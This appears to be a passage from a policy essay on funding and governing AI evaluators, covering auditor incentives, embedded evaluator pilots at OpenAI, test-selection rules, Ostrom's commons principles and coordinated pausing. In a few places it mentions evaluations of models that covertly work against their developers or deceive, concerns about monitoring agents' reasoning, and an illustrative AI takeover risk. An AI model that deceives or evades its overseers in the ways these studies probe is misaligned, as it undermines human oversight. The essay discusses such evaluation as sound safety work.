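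The greatest danger is that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and that fixing the fault would delay release at a cost of $50 million. A strict auditor always finds the fault if there is one, while a lenient auditor finds it one time in six.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 2 | 2 |
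| Expected cost of delay | 15 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **17** | **4.5** |
| Expected damages, at 80 for each missed fault | 0 | 20 |
| **Total if the developer pays damages** | **17** | **24.5** |

Without liability, the developer saves $12.5 million by hiring the lenient auditor. The strict auditor can't compete even by working for free. The auditor that finds less gets more clients, even if nobody offers a bribe. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the large companies' business.

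Liability reverses the choice if a missed fault would cost the developer more than the $50 million delay. As with other accidents, liability has little effect when victims can't prove their case or the developer can't pay. Licensing sets a minimum standard for auditors, but a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed firm. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor and billing the developer.

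Some evaluators have their own rules about conflicts of interest. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group generally charges clients a market rate but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. These rules deal well with conflicts over the current contract, but they can't remove the incentive to please a company that might hire the evaluator again.

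Evaluators funded by donations can have a different conflict of interest. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. Opponents can easily present this as a campaign for the evaluators' own jobs. He proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses with less of a political mission, while governments and civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide what to commission. This would work better if the customer were a tax-funded institute or a pooled fund rather than a developer.

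### An international consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a joint body whose members would include developers and outside evaluators. The body would coordinate evaluations, produce standards and help organise the response when a test reveals a danger.

A consortium would be useful partly because it would reduce administrative work. If five developers, ten evaluators and four regulators all deal with one another directly, there are 110 pairs from different groups, and each pair may need its own agreement about access and secrecy. If they all deal with one consortium instead, they need only 19 agreements.

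A consortium could also direct evaluators to neglected risks. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators and found that those working with the leading developers seemed to focus only on extreme risks, such as a model that copies itself or helps with weapons. They argued that other large harms, including some that AI already causes, received too little attention. Evaluators who each choose their own projects may all test models for hacking ability and neglect their effects on financial systems.

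Developers with a seat in the consortium that tests their models could try to weaken its standards. However, a consortium without developers might have no access to unreleased models. A reasonable compromise would let developers advise on methods and security but not vote on tests of their own models or on the choice of evaluator.

The proposal leaves raising the money to a later stage. If contributions are voluntary, each country has a reason to let the others pay, just as each developer does with a pooled fund. A consortium is therefore better at dividing testing among evaluators than at paying for it, and would probably need money from taxes or a levy.

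### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, developers began offering to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching promise on 12 September. Altman said they would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

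Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. It is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but wrote on its blog that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". It was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own money.

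Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after a dispute about contact with outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records.

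OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He was the main technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had actually fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied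 sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

These statements don't settle whether the researchers shared anything they weren't allowed to. Either way, the dismissals could leave other employees unsure which conversations with an evaluator are safe. They would then probably say less, and the evaluator would learn less even if its funding were independent. The three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That hadn't happened by 16 November, when METR was one of four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

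| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success, and the monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected |
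| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

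Refusing a fee therefore removes only one of the ways a developer can influence an evaluator. The most important restriction may be that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and outsiders have no other way to test it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also says that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Evaluators who can't see the withheld information may find it hard to tell which reason applies. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees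 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer's engineers find faults is useful, but the public needs an evaluator whose main audience is outside the developer.

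The pilots give evaluators much more than the four working days that SecureBio had with Astra, but they fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

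OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may therefore have had some effect despite having no legal force, though OpenAI was also under pressure from the break-ins and a new lawsuit by California. The company still chose the evaluators and agreed the limits of each project with them.

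### Which models should evaluators test?

Suppose ten developers are each about to release a model, and an evaluator has time to test two. Two of the models have a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and the other eight have a 5% chance. For simplicity, a test always finds a flaw if there is one. With these invented figures, the rules give the following results:

| Rule | Average number of flaws found | Chance of a test for the developer ranked third by risk |
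|---|---|---|
| Developers volunteer, and the safest come forward | 0.10 | It decides |
| First come, first served, in an order unrelated to risk | 0.20 | Depends on when it applies |
| Random selection | 0.20 | 20% |
| Highest risk | 0.60 | None |
| One test by risk, one at random from the rest | 0.38 | 11% |

Testing the riskiest models finds the most flaws, but the evaluator has to estimate risk before it has tested anything. It could use the model's training compute, the results for earlier models, and whether the new one can act on the internet without supervision. If these don't predict risk, the rule does no better than a lottery. Developers also have a reason to make their models look less risky, since a model ranked outside the top two won't be tested.

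Random selection keeps every developer uncertain about whether it will be tested. Suppose a developer knows about a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix now, or $50 million if an evaluator found it. Fixing it now is worthwhile if the chance of a test is above 10%, and random selection puts every developer above that threshold. Testing by risk alone gives the third-ranked developer no reason to fix the flaw, while the mixed rule gives it just enough reason.

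First come, first served is easy to check and hard for officials to manipulate, but it gives developers a reason to apply before their models are ready. It makes most sense for routine tests that nearly everyone will get. Letting developers decide which models are tested works well for tests they want for their own engineers, but it protects the public poorly from a careless company.

Evaluators also have biases about what to look for. Leicht argues that the press rewards frightening discoveries about what a model can do, and that a 1% chance of bad behaviour makes almost as good a headline as a 50% chance. Developers may welcome such results because a dangerous ability is also an impressive one. Work on how often a model misbehaves gets less attention, so an institute or a fund may need to pay for it specifically.

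He also warns that people will learn to ignore evaluations if alarming results never affect a release. He proposes that each evaluation lead to a recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, which someone other than the evaluator could make. In the example, the $50 million cost persuades developers to fix their flaws. If a developer can release the model unchanged after a bad result, that cost may be close to zero, and the developer would have little reason to be careful even under a perfect rule for choosing which models to test. A lottery also needs legal backing, because a developer with something to hide could otherwise decline the test if selected.

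## Can AI developers govern shared resources among themselves?

Farmers and fishers have often made rules for a shared resource without waiting for a government. AI developers could try the same with a jointly funded team of evaluators, or with a promise to train more capable models more slowly. Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles are a natural starting point for judging whether such arrangements would last. She published them in 1990, after she and her colleagues at Indiana University had gathered case studies of people managing common-pool resources. The principles describe general features that the longest-lived arrangements shared, such as users who could change the rules themselves, although no specific rule was common to all of them.

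The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico, groups of farmers who share irrigation ditches, show some of these features. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reports that an acequia normally allocates both water and maintenance duties in proportion to members' land. When water is scarce, the rule changes so that every member gets enough to survive. Farmers water one section of the system at a time, so neighbours can easily see who is taking water out of turn. Communities take disputes with each other to court, and court agreements from more than 100 years ago are still the basis for sharing water today.

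| Principle | In plain words | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Boundaries** | Everyone knows who may use the resource, and where the resource ends | Users: 53 of 63. Resource: 29 of 42 |
| **2. Fitting rules** | The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more | Local fit: 25 of 30. Contributions: 20 of 22 |
| **3. A say in the rules** | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | 36 of 49 |
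| **4. Monitoring** | Somebody checks on users and the resource, and answers to the users | Checks: 50 of 63. Answers to users: 35 of 38 |
| **5. Graduated penalties** | Small or first offences bring small penalties, and worse ones bring larger penalties | 25 of 36 |
| **6. Dispute resolution** | Users can settle quarrels quickly and cheaply | 32 of 42 |
| **7. Freedom to organise** | Governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules | 35 of 51 |
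| **8. Nested layers** | Small groups belong to larger bodies that handle wider problems | 34 of 51 |

The last column comes from the same review, in which Cox and colleagues examined 91 studies and coded 77 separate cases. A case fits a principle if the principle was present and the users managed the resource successfully, or if it was absent and they failed. The totals differ because many case studies don't mention every principle.

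### How strong is the evidence?

At least twice as many cases support each principle as contradict it, but some principles make much more difference than others. Where monitors answered to the users, 27 of 28 cases succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 where they didn't. With nested layers, 27 of 40 cases succeeded, compared with 4 of 11 without. Nesting is the only principle whose link with success is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

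Two forests in Nepal show why it matters whom the monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, the villagers hired two guards, paid them with a contribution from each household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, although villagers had traditionally gathered fallen twigs for firewood and leaves for animal bedding. Most people in Dhulikhel disobeyed the ban, and by the end of the study they were overusing the forest.

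These are associations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. A statistical study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, which it attributed to villagers hiring guards when a forest is already in trouble. Cox and colleagues also relied on each case's author to judge both whether the arrangement succeeded and whether the principles were present, so an author who admired the principles could have been more inclined to see them in successful cases. Many of the studies came from a library at Ostrom's own research centre. The review is good evidence that the principles often accompany success, but much weaker evidence that adding one to a failing arrangement would make it succeed.

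The review covered only community cases and leaves open whether the principles work on a larger scale. AI developers are an unusual case because an agreement among frontier developers might have only five members, fewer than most villages, but each would have thousands of employees and customers around the world.

### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

Researchers can change one condition at a time in an experiment, which they can rarely do in the field. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested three ways for users of a common-pool resource to govern themselves. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could punish each other but not talk. A third set had one discussion and could then punish each other.

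Game theory predicts that talk alone won't reduce overuse, because a player can promise restraint and then take as much as before. But Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* reported that letting players communicate reduced overuse and raised their joint earnings. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work, many people also gave up some of their own money to enforce rules by punishing free-riders.

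Punishment doesn't always help, however. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not players could also make agreements. Informal agreements worked significantly better. For AI developers, this suggests starting with regular discussions rather than a schedule of fines. But in these experiments, a bad agreement could hurt only the players themselves.

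### Where AI institutions are weak

Garrido-Merchán uses the eight principles to look for gaps in how groups govern AI. For each principle at each of his five layers of AI, he rates how developed existing institutions are on a four-point scale. Data has the most even ratings, partly because groups can pool it through established legal forms such as trusts and cooperatives. Monitoring is strong for compute and models, but only emerging for energy, which is the weakest layer overall. Graduated penalties are the weakest principle, because most groups can do little to a member except expel it.

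The ratings are his own judgement of the published evidence, with no independent check reported, and he calls the result "a map, not a measurement." The matrix shows where he thinks institutions exist but not whether they succeeded, which the 2010 review did record for its cases. This weakens his main conclusion that durable commons pool several layers at once. One of his examples is BLOOM, a language model that an open collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. It shows that such a group can finish a model, but not that the arrangement would last for decades like an irrigation district. A group that pools more layers also has more chances to score well on some principle.

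A simpler explanation for the weakness in graduated penalties is that a group can only punish a member by withholding something. It can cut a member's chip-hours by a tenth, but it can't take back a benchmark the member has already downloaded. Penalties should therefore be easier to design for excludable goods, such as a testing team's time, than for public goods.

### Five developers share a testing team

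Suppose five developers jointly pay for a team of testers. The boundaries are clear, because the team knows which five developers it serves and counts its time in staff-weeks. The developers would still have to agree on when a slightly altered model counts as a new one.

Dividing the team's time in proportion to payments would satisfy the second principle in an ordinary month, but could work badly in a busy one. Suppose three members who pay in the ratio 60:20:20 release models at the same time. If the team has 12 staff-weeks, they get 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4. If setting up a test again takes two staff-weeks, the two smaller members each have only 0.4 staff-weeks left for searching.

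The acequias' rule for dry years would do better. If each member is guaranteed 3.5 staff-weeks and the largest payer receives the rest, that payer gets 5 and the other two get 3.5 each. With a 50% chance of finding a flaw per staff-week, as in the earlier example, the average number of flaws found rises from 1.5 to 2.2. The largest payer would have a reason to leave unless it got extra time in quiet months.

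Monitoring is the hardest principle to apply to a shared testing pool. Checking how many staff-weeks each member has used is easy, but the testers are also monitors, because they look for dangerous faults in the members' models. According to the field evidence, monitors should answer to the users. This works in a fishery because every fisher loses fish when a warden is lax. In a testing pool, each developer wants strict tests for its rivals and a lenient test for itself, and five developers who controlled the rules could agree on lenient tests for everyone. Most of the harm would fall on their customers and the public. The members could reasonably vote on schedules and fees, but the evaluators should decide how to test and what to publish.

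Graduated penalties would be straightforward at first. A developer that gave late notice of a release could lose its place in the queue, and after a second offence it could lose a tenth of its yearly evaluation time. Expulsion, the usual final penalty, protects the fish in a fishery, but it makes less sense here because the expelled developer's next model would go untested.

The remaining three principles are mostly practical. An arbitrator would have to settle disputes within a day or two, because a dispute over access could otherwise last longer than the test itself. Governments would need to accept that competitors can share testers. Specialist teams for biology or hacking could work inside the pool, and the pool could adopt methods from a wider body that serves several countries.

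### An agreement to slow down

The second case is a limit on the pace of training itself. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
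4. The developers study the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause also covers the publication of related research, and developers restrict access to similar models that are already in use. They can't restrict access to open-weight models, so members would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that developers should pause after detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The proposal doesn't define which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous or which models are similar enough to stop, and those details could determine how many training runs a discovery stops.

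In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. A company can accept evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but coordination requires them to take part. The White House accord, also from September 2026, sets no limit on the pace of development.

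AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out options for a legal limit, though developers could write similar rules into a contract. One option would require each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use AI for AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. The table applies the eight principles to such agreements.

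| Principle | What a pacing agreement would need | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Boundaries** | A list of members and of the models it covers | New and foreign developers may stay outside |
| **2. Fitting rules** | A limit that follows the danger and shares the cost | Equal percentage cuts preserve the leader's advantage |
| **3. A say in the rules** | Votes on when to pause and resume | The people at risk are not members |
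| **4. Monitoring** | Auditors who can see how companies use their chips | Compute is measurable, but risk mostly isn't |
| **5. Graduated penalties** | Gradual cuts to an offender's training allowance | Rivals can't take away its chips |
| **6. Dispute resolution** | A quick ruling on whether a model failed | Waiting costs money, and continuing may be dangerous |
| **7. Freedom to organise** | Permission from competition authorities | The agreement restricts output |
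| **8. Nested layers** | National limits within an international one | No authority can easily punish a powerful state |

The second principle would cause arguments from the start. If one developer has a million chips and another has 200,000, an allowance of 5% of each developer's chips gives them 50,000 and 10,000. The larger developer would probably find this fair, while the smaller one would see a rule that stopped it from catching up. If each got the same number of chips, the larger developer would probably be the one to object.

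Cox and colleagues recommend separating monitoring users from monitoring the resource. An auditor of a pacing agreement could do much of the user monitoring by checking compute records. But a company could meet the 70% rule while an outside customer used its models to produce training data and sold it back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Even perfect records of chip use would not measure risk, so the members might comply with a limit that was far too high.

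Another problem is that auditors may not be able to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The group's rule for safety research addresses this by requiring companies, by default, to publish the code and results of everything they do with the 25%. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the discovery with every competitor. The rule deliberately makes the research a public good, so that free-riding discourages capability work, which regulators want less of. The drawback is that companies may keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which could make the results less useful.

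### Is the promise worth keeping?

AI developers are few, they expect to deal with each other again, and outsiders can measure much of their compute. These conditions favour an agreement among them, and a simple model with invented figures shows how far they help. Suppose each developer earns 10 a quarter while everyone keeps to the agreed limit. A developer that secretly breaks it earns 16 a quarter until the others find out. The agreement then collapses and everyone earns 6 a quarter.

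Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next quarter's earnings compared with this quarter's, between 0 and 1. If cheating stays secret for k quarters, keeping the promise pays when

δᵏ ≥ (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 0.6

| Quarters before discovery | Smallest δ that keeps the developer honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.88 |

Even a fairly impatient developer will keep an agreement if the others would quickly discover a breach. They discover breaches sooner when compute is measurable and the group is small, and later when training is secret. Whistleblowers could also help, and Alaga and Schuett suggest a protected channel for employees to report skipped evaluations.

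Fast change works against the agreement in two ways. A developer that thinks the race will be over in two years gives less weight to later earnings. It may also expect a short head start to become permanent. If a cheater still earned more than 10 a quarter after discovery, no value of δ below 1 would deter it from cheating. Fishers rarely face that temptation, because a large catch this spring doesn't let one boat take over the whole fishery permanently.

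Developers outside the agreement make restraint harder to sustain. If a foreign rival takes enough customers to reduce the members' earnings from 10 to 8, and nothing else changes, the smallest δ that sustains restraint rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even when members discover cheating within a quarter. AI Futures Project replies that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reply while Chinese developers are behind, but it becomes less convincing as they approach the frontier, since they would then depend less on American work.

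Members can also arrange to lose less by pausing. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that developers should plan other uses for idle chips and avoid promising release dates. In the model, this narrows the gap between 10 and 16, which makes cheating less attractive without more surveillance.

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to produce less is usually a cartel, and American and European competition law generally forbids it. Suspicion is reasonable in this case because five developers that delay their next models by six months can keep selling the old ones with little fear that a better product will appear. Customers wait longer and may pay more. Outsiders could find it difficult to tell whether the developers paused because of a danger or for profit.

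Alaga and Schuett treat antitrust, the American name for competition law, as an obstacle that particularly needs a solution. The four versions of their scheme probably carry different legal risks:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. There is no agreement to attack, but also no promise that anyone can enforce.
- Developers agree with one another to pause. This gives the clearest commitment and looks most like a cartel.
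- Developers sign contracts with the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails. They exchange less information, but still restrict their output together.
- The law requires the pause. Companies are then obeying a public rule instead of making a private bargain.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that having a third party relay test results could avoid some legal concerns. This would keep rivals from discussing their plans with each other, but they would still be promising to stop work. A competition authority could approve an agreement in advance if the members limited it to specific dangers, published the reasons for each pause and set a date for it to end. The authority might also require the members to keep competing on price.

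In laboratory experiments, talking was the most reliable way for players to stop overusing a shared resource, but competition lawyers will often tell rival companies to talk as little as possible. A shared testing team is easier to defend under competition law, because its testers need to know about models and release dates, while the member companies don't need to learn each other's prices or plans.

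### Most of the victims are not members

Even if every developer keeps an agreement, it may protect the developers rather than the outsiders they harm. The herders and fishers Ostrom studied mostly suffered from their own overuse, so a rule that was good for the group was usually good for the people at risk. In the earlier example of five developers on a lake, a perfect agreement among the developers limited activity to 6 units, but the best level was 4 when the fishers' losses were included.

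Singleton and Taylor, two critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss, argued that the successful groups Ostrom studied were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this explained why some groups could fulfil her principles while others couldn't. AI developers are vulnerable to each other to some extent, because one company's accident can frighten every company's customers and bring new regulation for the whole industry. Whether this is enough for them to govern shared resources depends on how large their shared loss is compared with everybody else's.

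Suppose an accident at any of five AI developers would cost the public $100 billion and each of the five developers $5 billion in lost business. A precaution that reduces the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $1.25 billion to everyone together, $250 million to the five developers as a group, and $50 million to a single developer. If the precaution costs $200 million, the developers will buy it as a group but not alone. If it costs $500 million, even the group will refuse, although the benefit to everyone is more than twice the cost.

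Self-government is therefore worth having in this example, because it makes the developers take into account 20% of the damage instead of 4%. But the five would still ignore the other 80% however well they cooperated, even with better monitoring and fairer votes among themselves.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so they can't ignore the risk as they might ignore pollution in a distant town. But their incentives would still differ from the public's. A successful developer's owners could become extremely rich, while most people would gain much less and face the same risk of death. The owners might therefore rationally accept a gamble that most people would refuse. Many of the developers' employees seem worried about this gamble, since more than 1,000 of them asked a government to help set the pace of AI development.

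### Would public oversight bring outsiders in?

A natural remedy is to put the developers' agreement inside a larger public system, where a public body could represent people the developers leave out. Garrido-Merchán recommends nested institutions of this kind, and the acequias have long relied on courts to settle disputes between communities.

The field evidence supports this reply less than it first appears to. Nested layers have the weakest record of the eight principles, and of the 20 failures with information on nested layers, 13 had them. The review also recorded only whether governance had several layers, not whether the upper layer protected anyone outside the group of users. For example, a court that divides water between two farming communities is solving a problem among users, and both communities can bring their own case.

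Dhulikhel's forest also shows how public intervention can fail. The municipality imposed a total ban without considering what villagers knew about the forest and needed from it, and lost their cooperation. It would be better for the public body to decide how much risk or harm is acceptable and for the developers to decide how to stay within that limit. On the lake, officials would set the total at 4 units and the five developers would divide it among themselves. In the testing pool, officials would decide which models need a test and how thorough it must be, and the members would schedule the tests.

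Garrido-Merchán suggests an elected allocation board or a council of user institutions to give users more control over public computing pools. That is a sensible way to divide chip-hours among researchers. A pacing agreement would need something else, because a board elected by users would leave out the people who might be harmed.

AI Futures Project's ideal form of public oversight of the pace of AI development is a limit on each company's risk, judged by several outside assessors with the same access as an employee. It expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute would give companies and governments less room to cheat because it would apply equally to every developer, but it would track the danger less closely.

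National oversight would represent only some of the people outside the AI companies. In an illustration by AI Futures Project, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and American regulation reduces this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the 40% works out to roughly 1% per company per month, a threshold the group itself calls "enormously high". These figures are only examples, but they show how a regulator could do its best for its own country and still accept an enormous risk on behalf of people elsewhere, who had no vote.

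An international layer of governance could give those people a voice, and the employees' letter asked for an international effort. But governments would then face the same problems. The few states with frontier developers could discover cheating and would deal with each other repeatedly, but no higher authority could easily fine them. They might also choose a pace that suited themselves. A country without a frontier developer could not offer to hold back its own training in return for a stricter limit, so it would need a vote from the beginning or something the leading states wanted, such as chip-making equipment or electricity.
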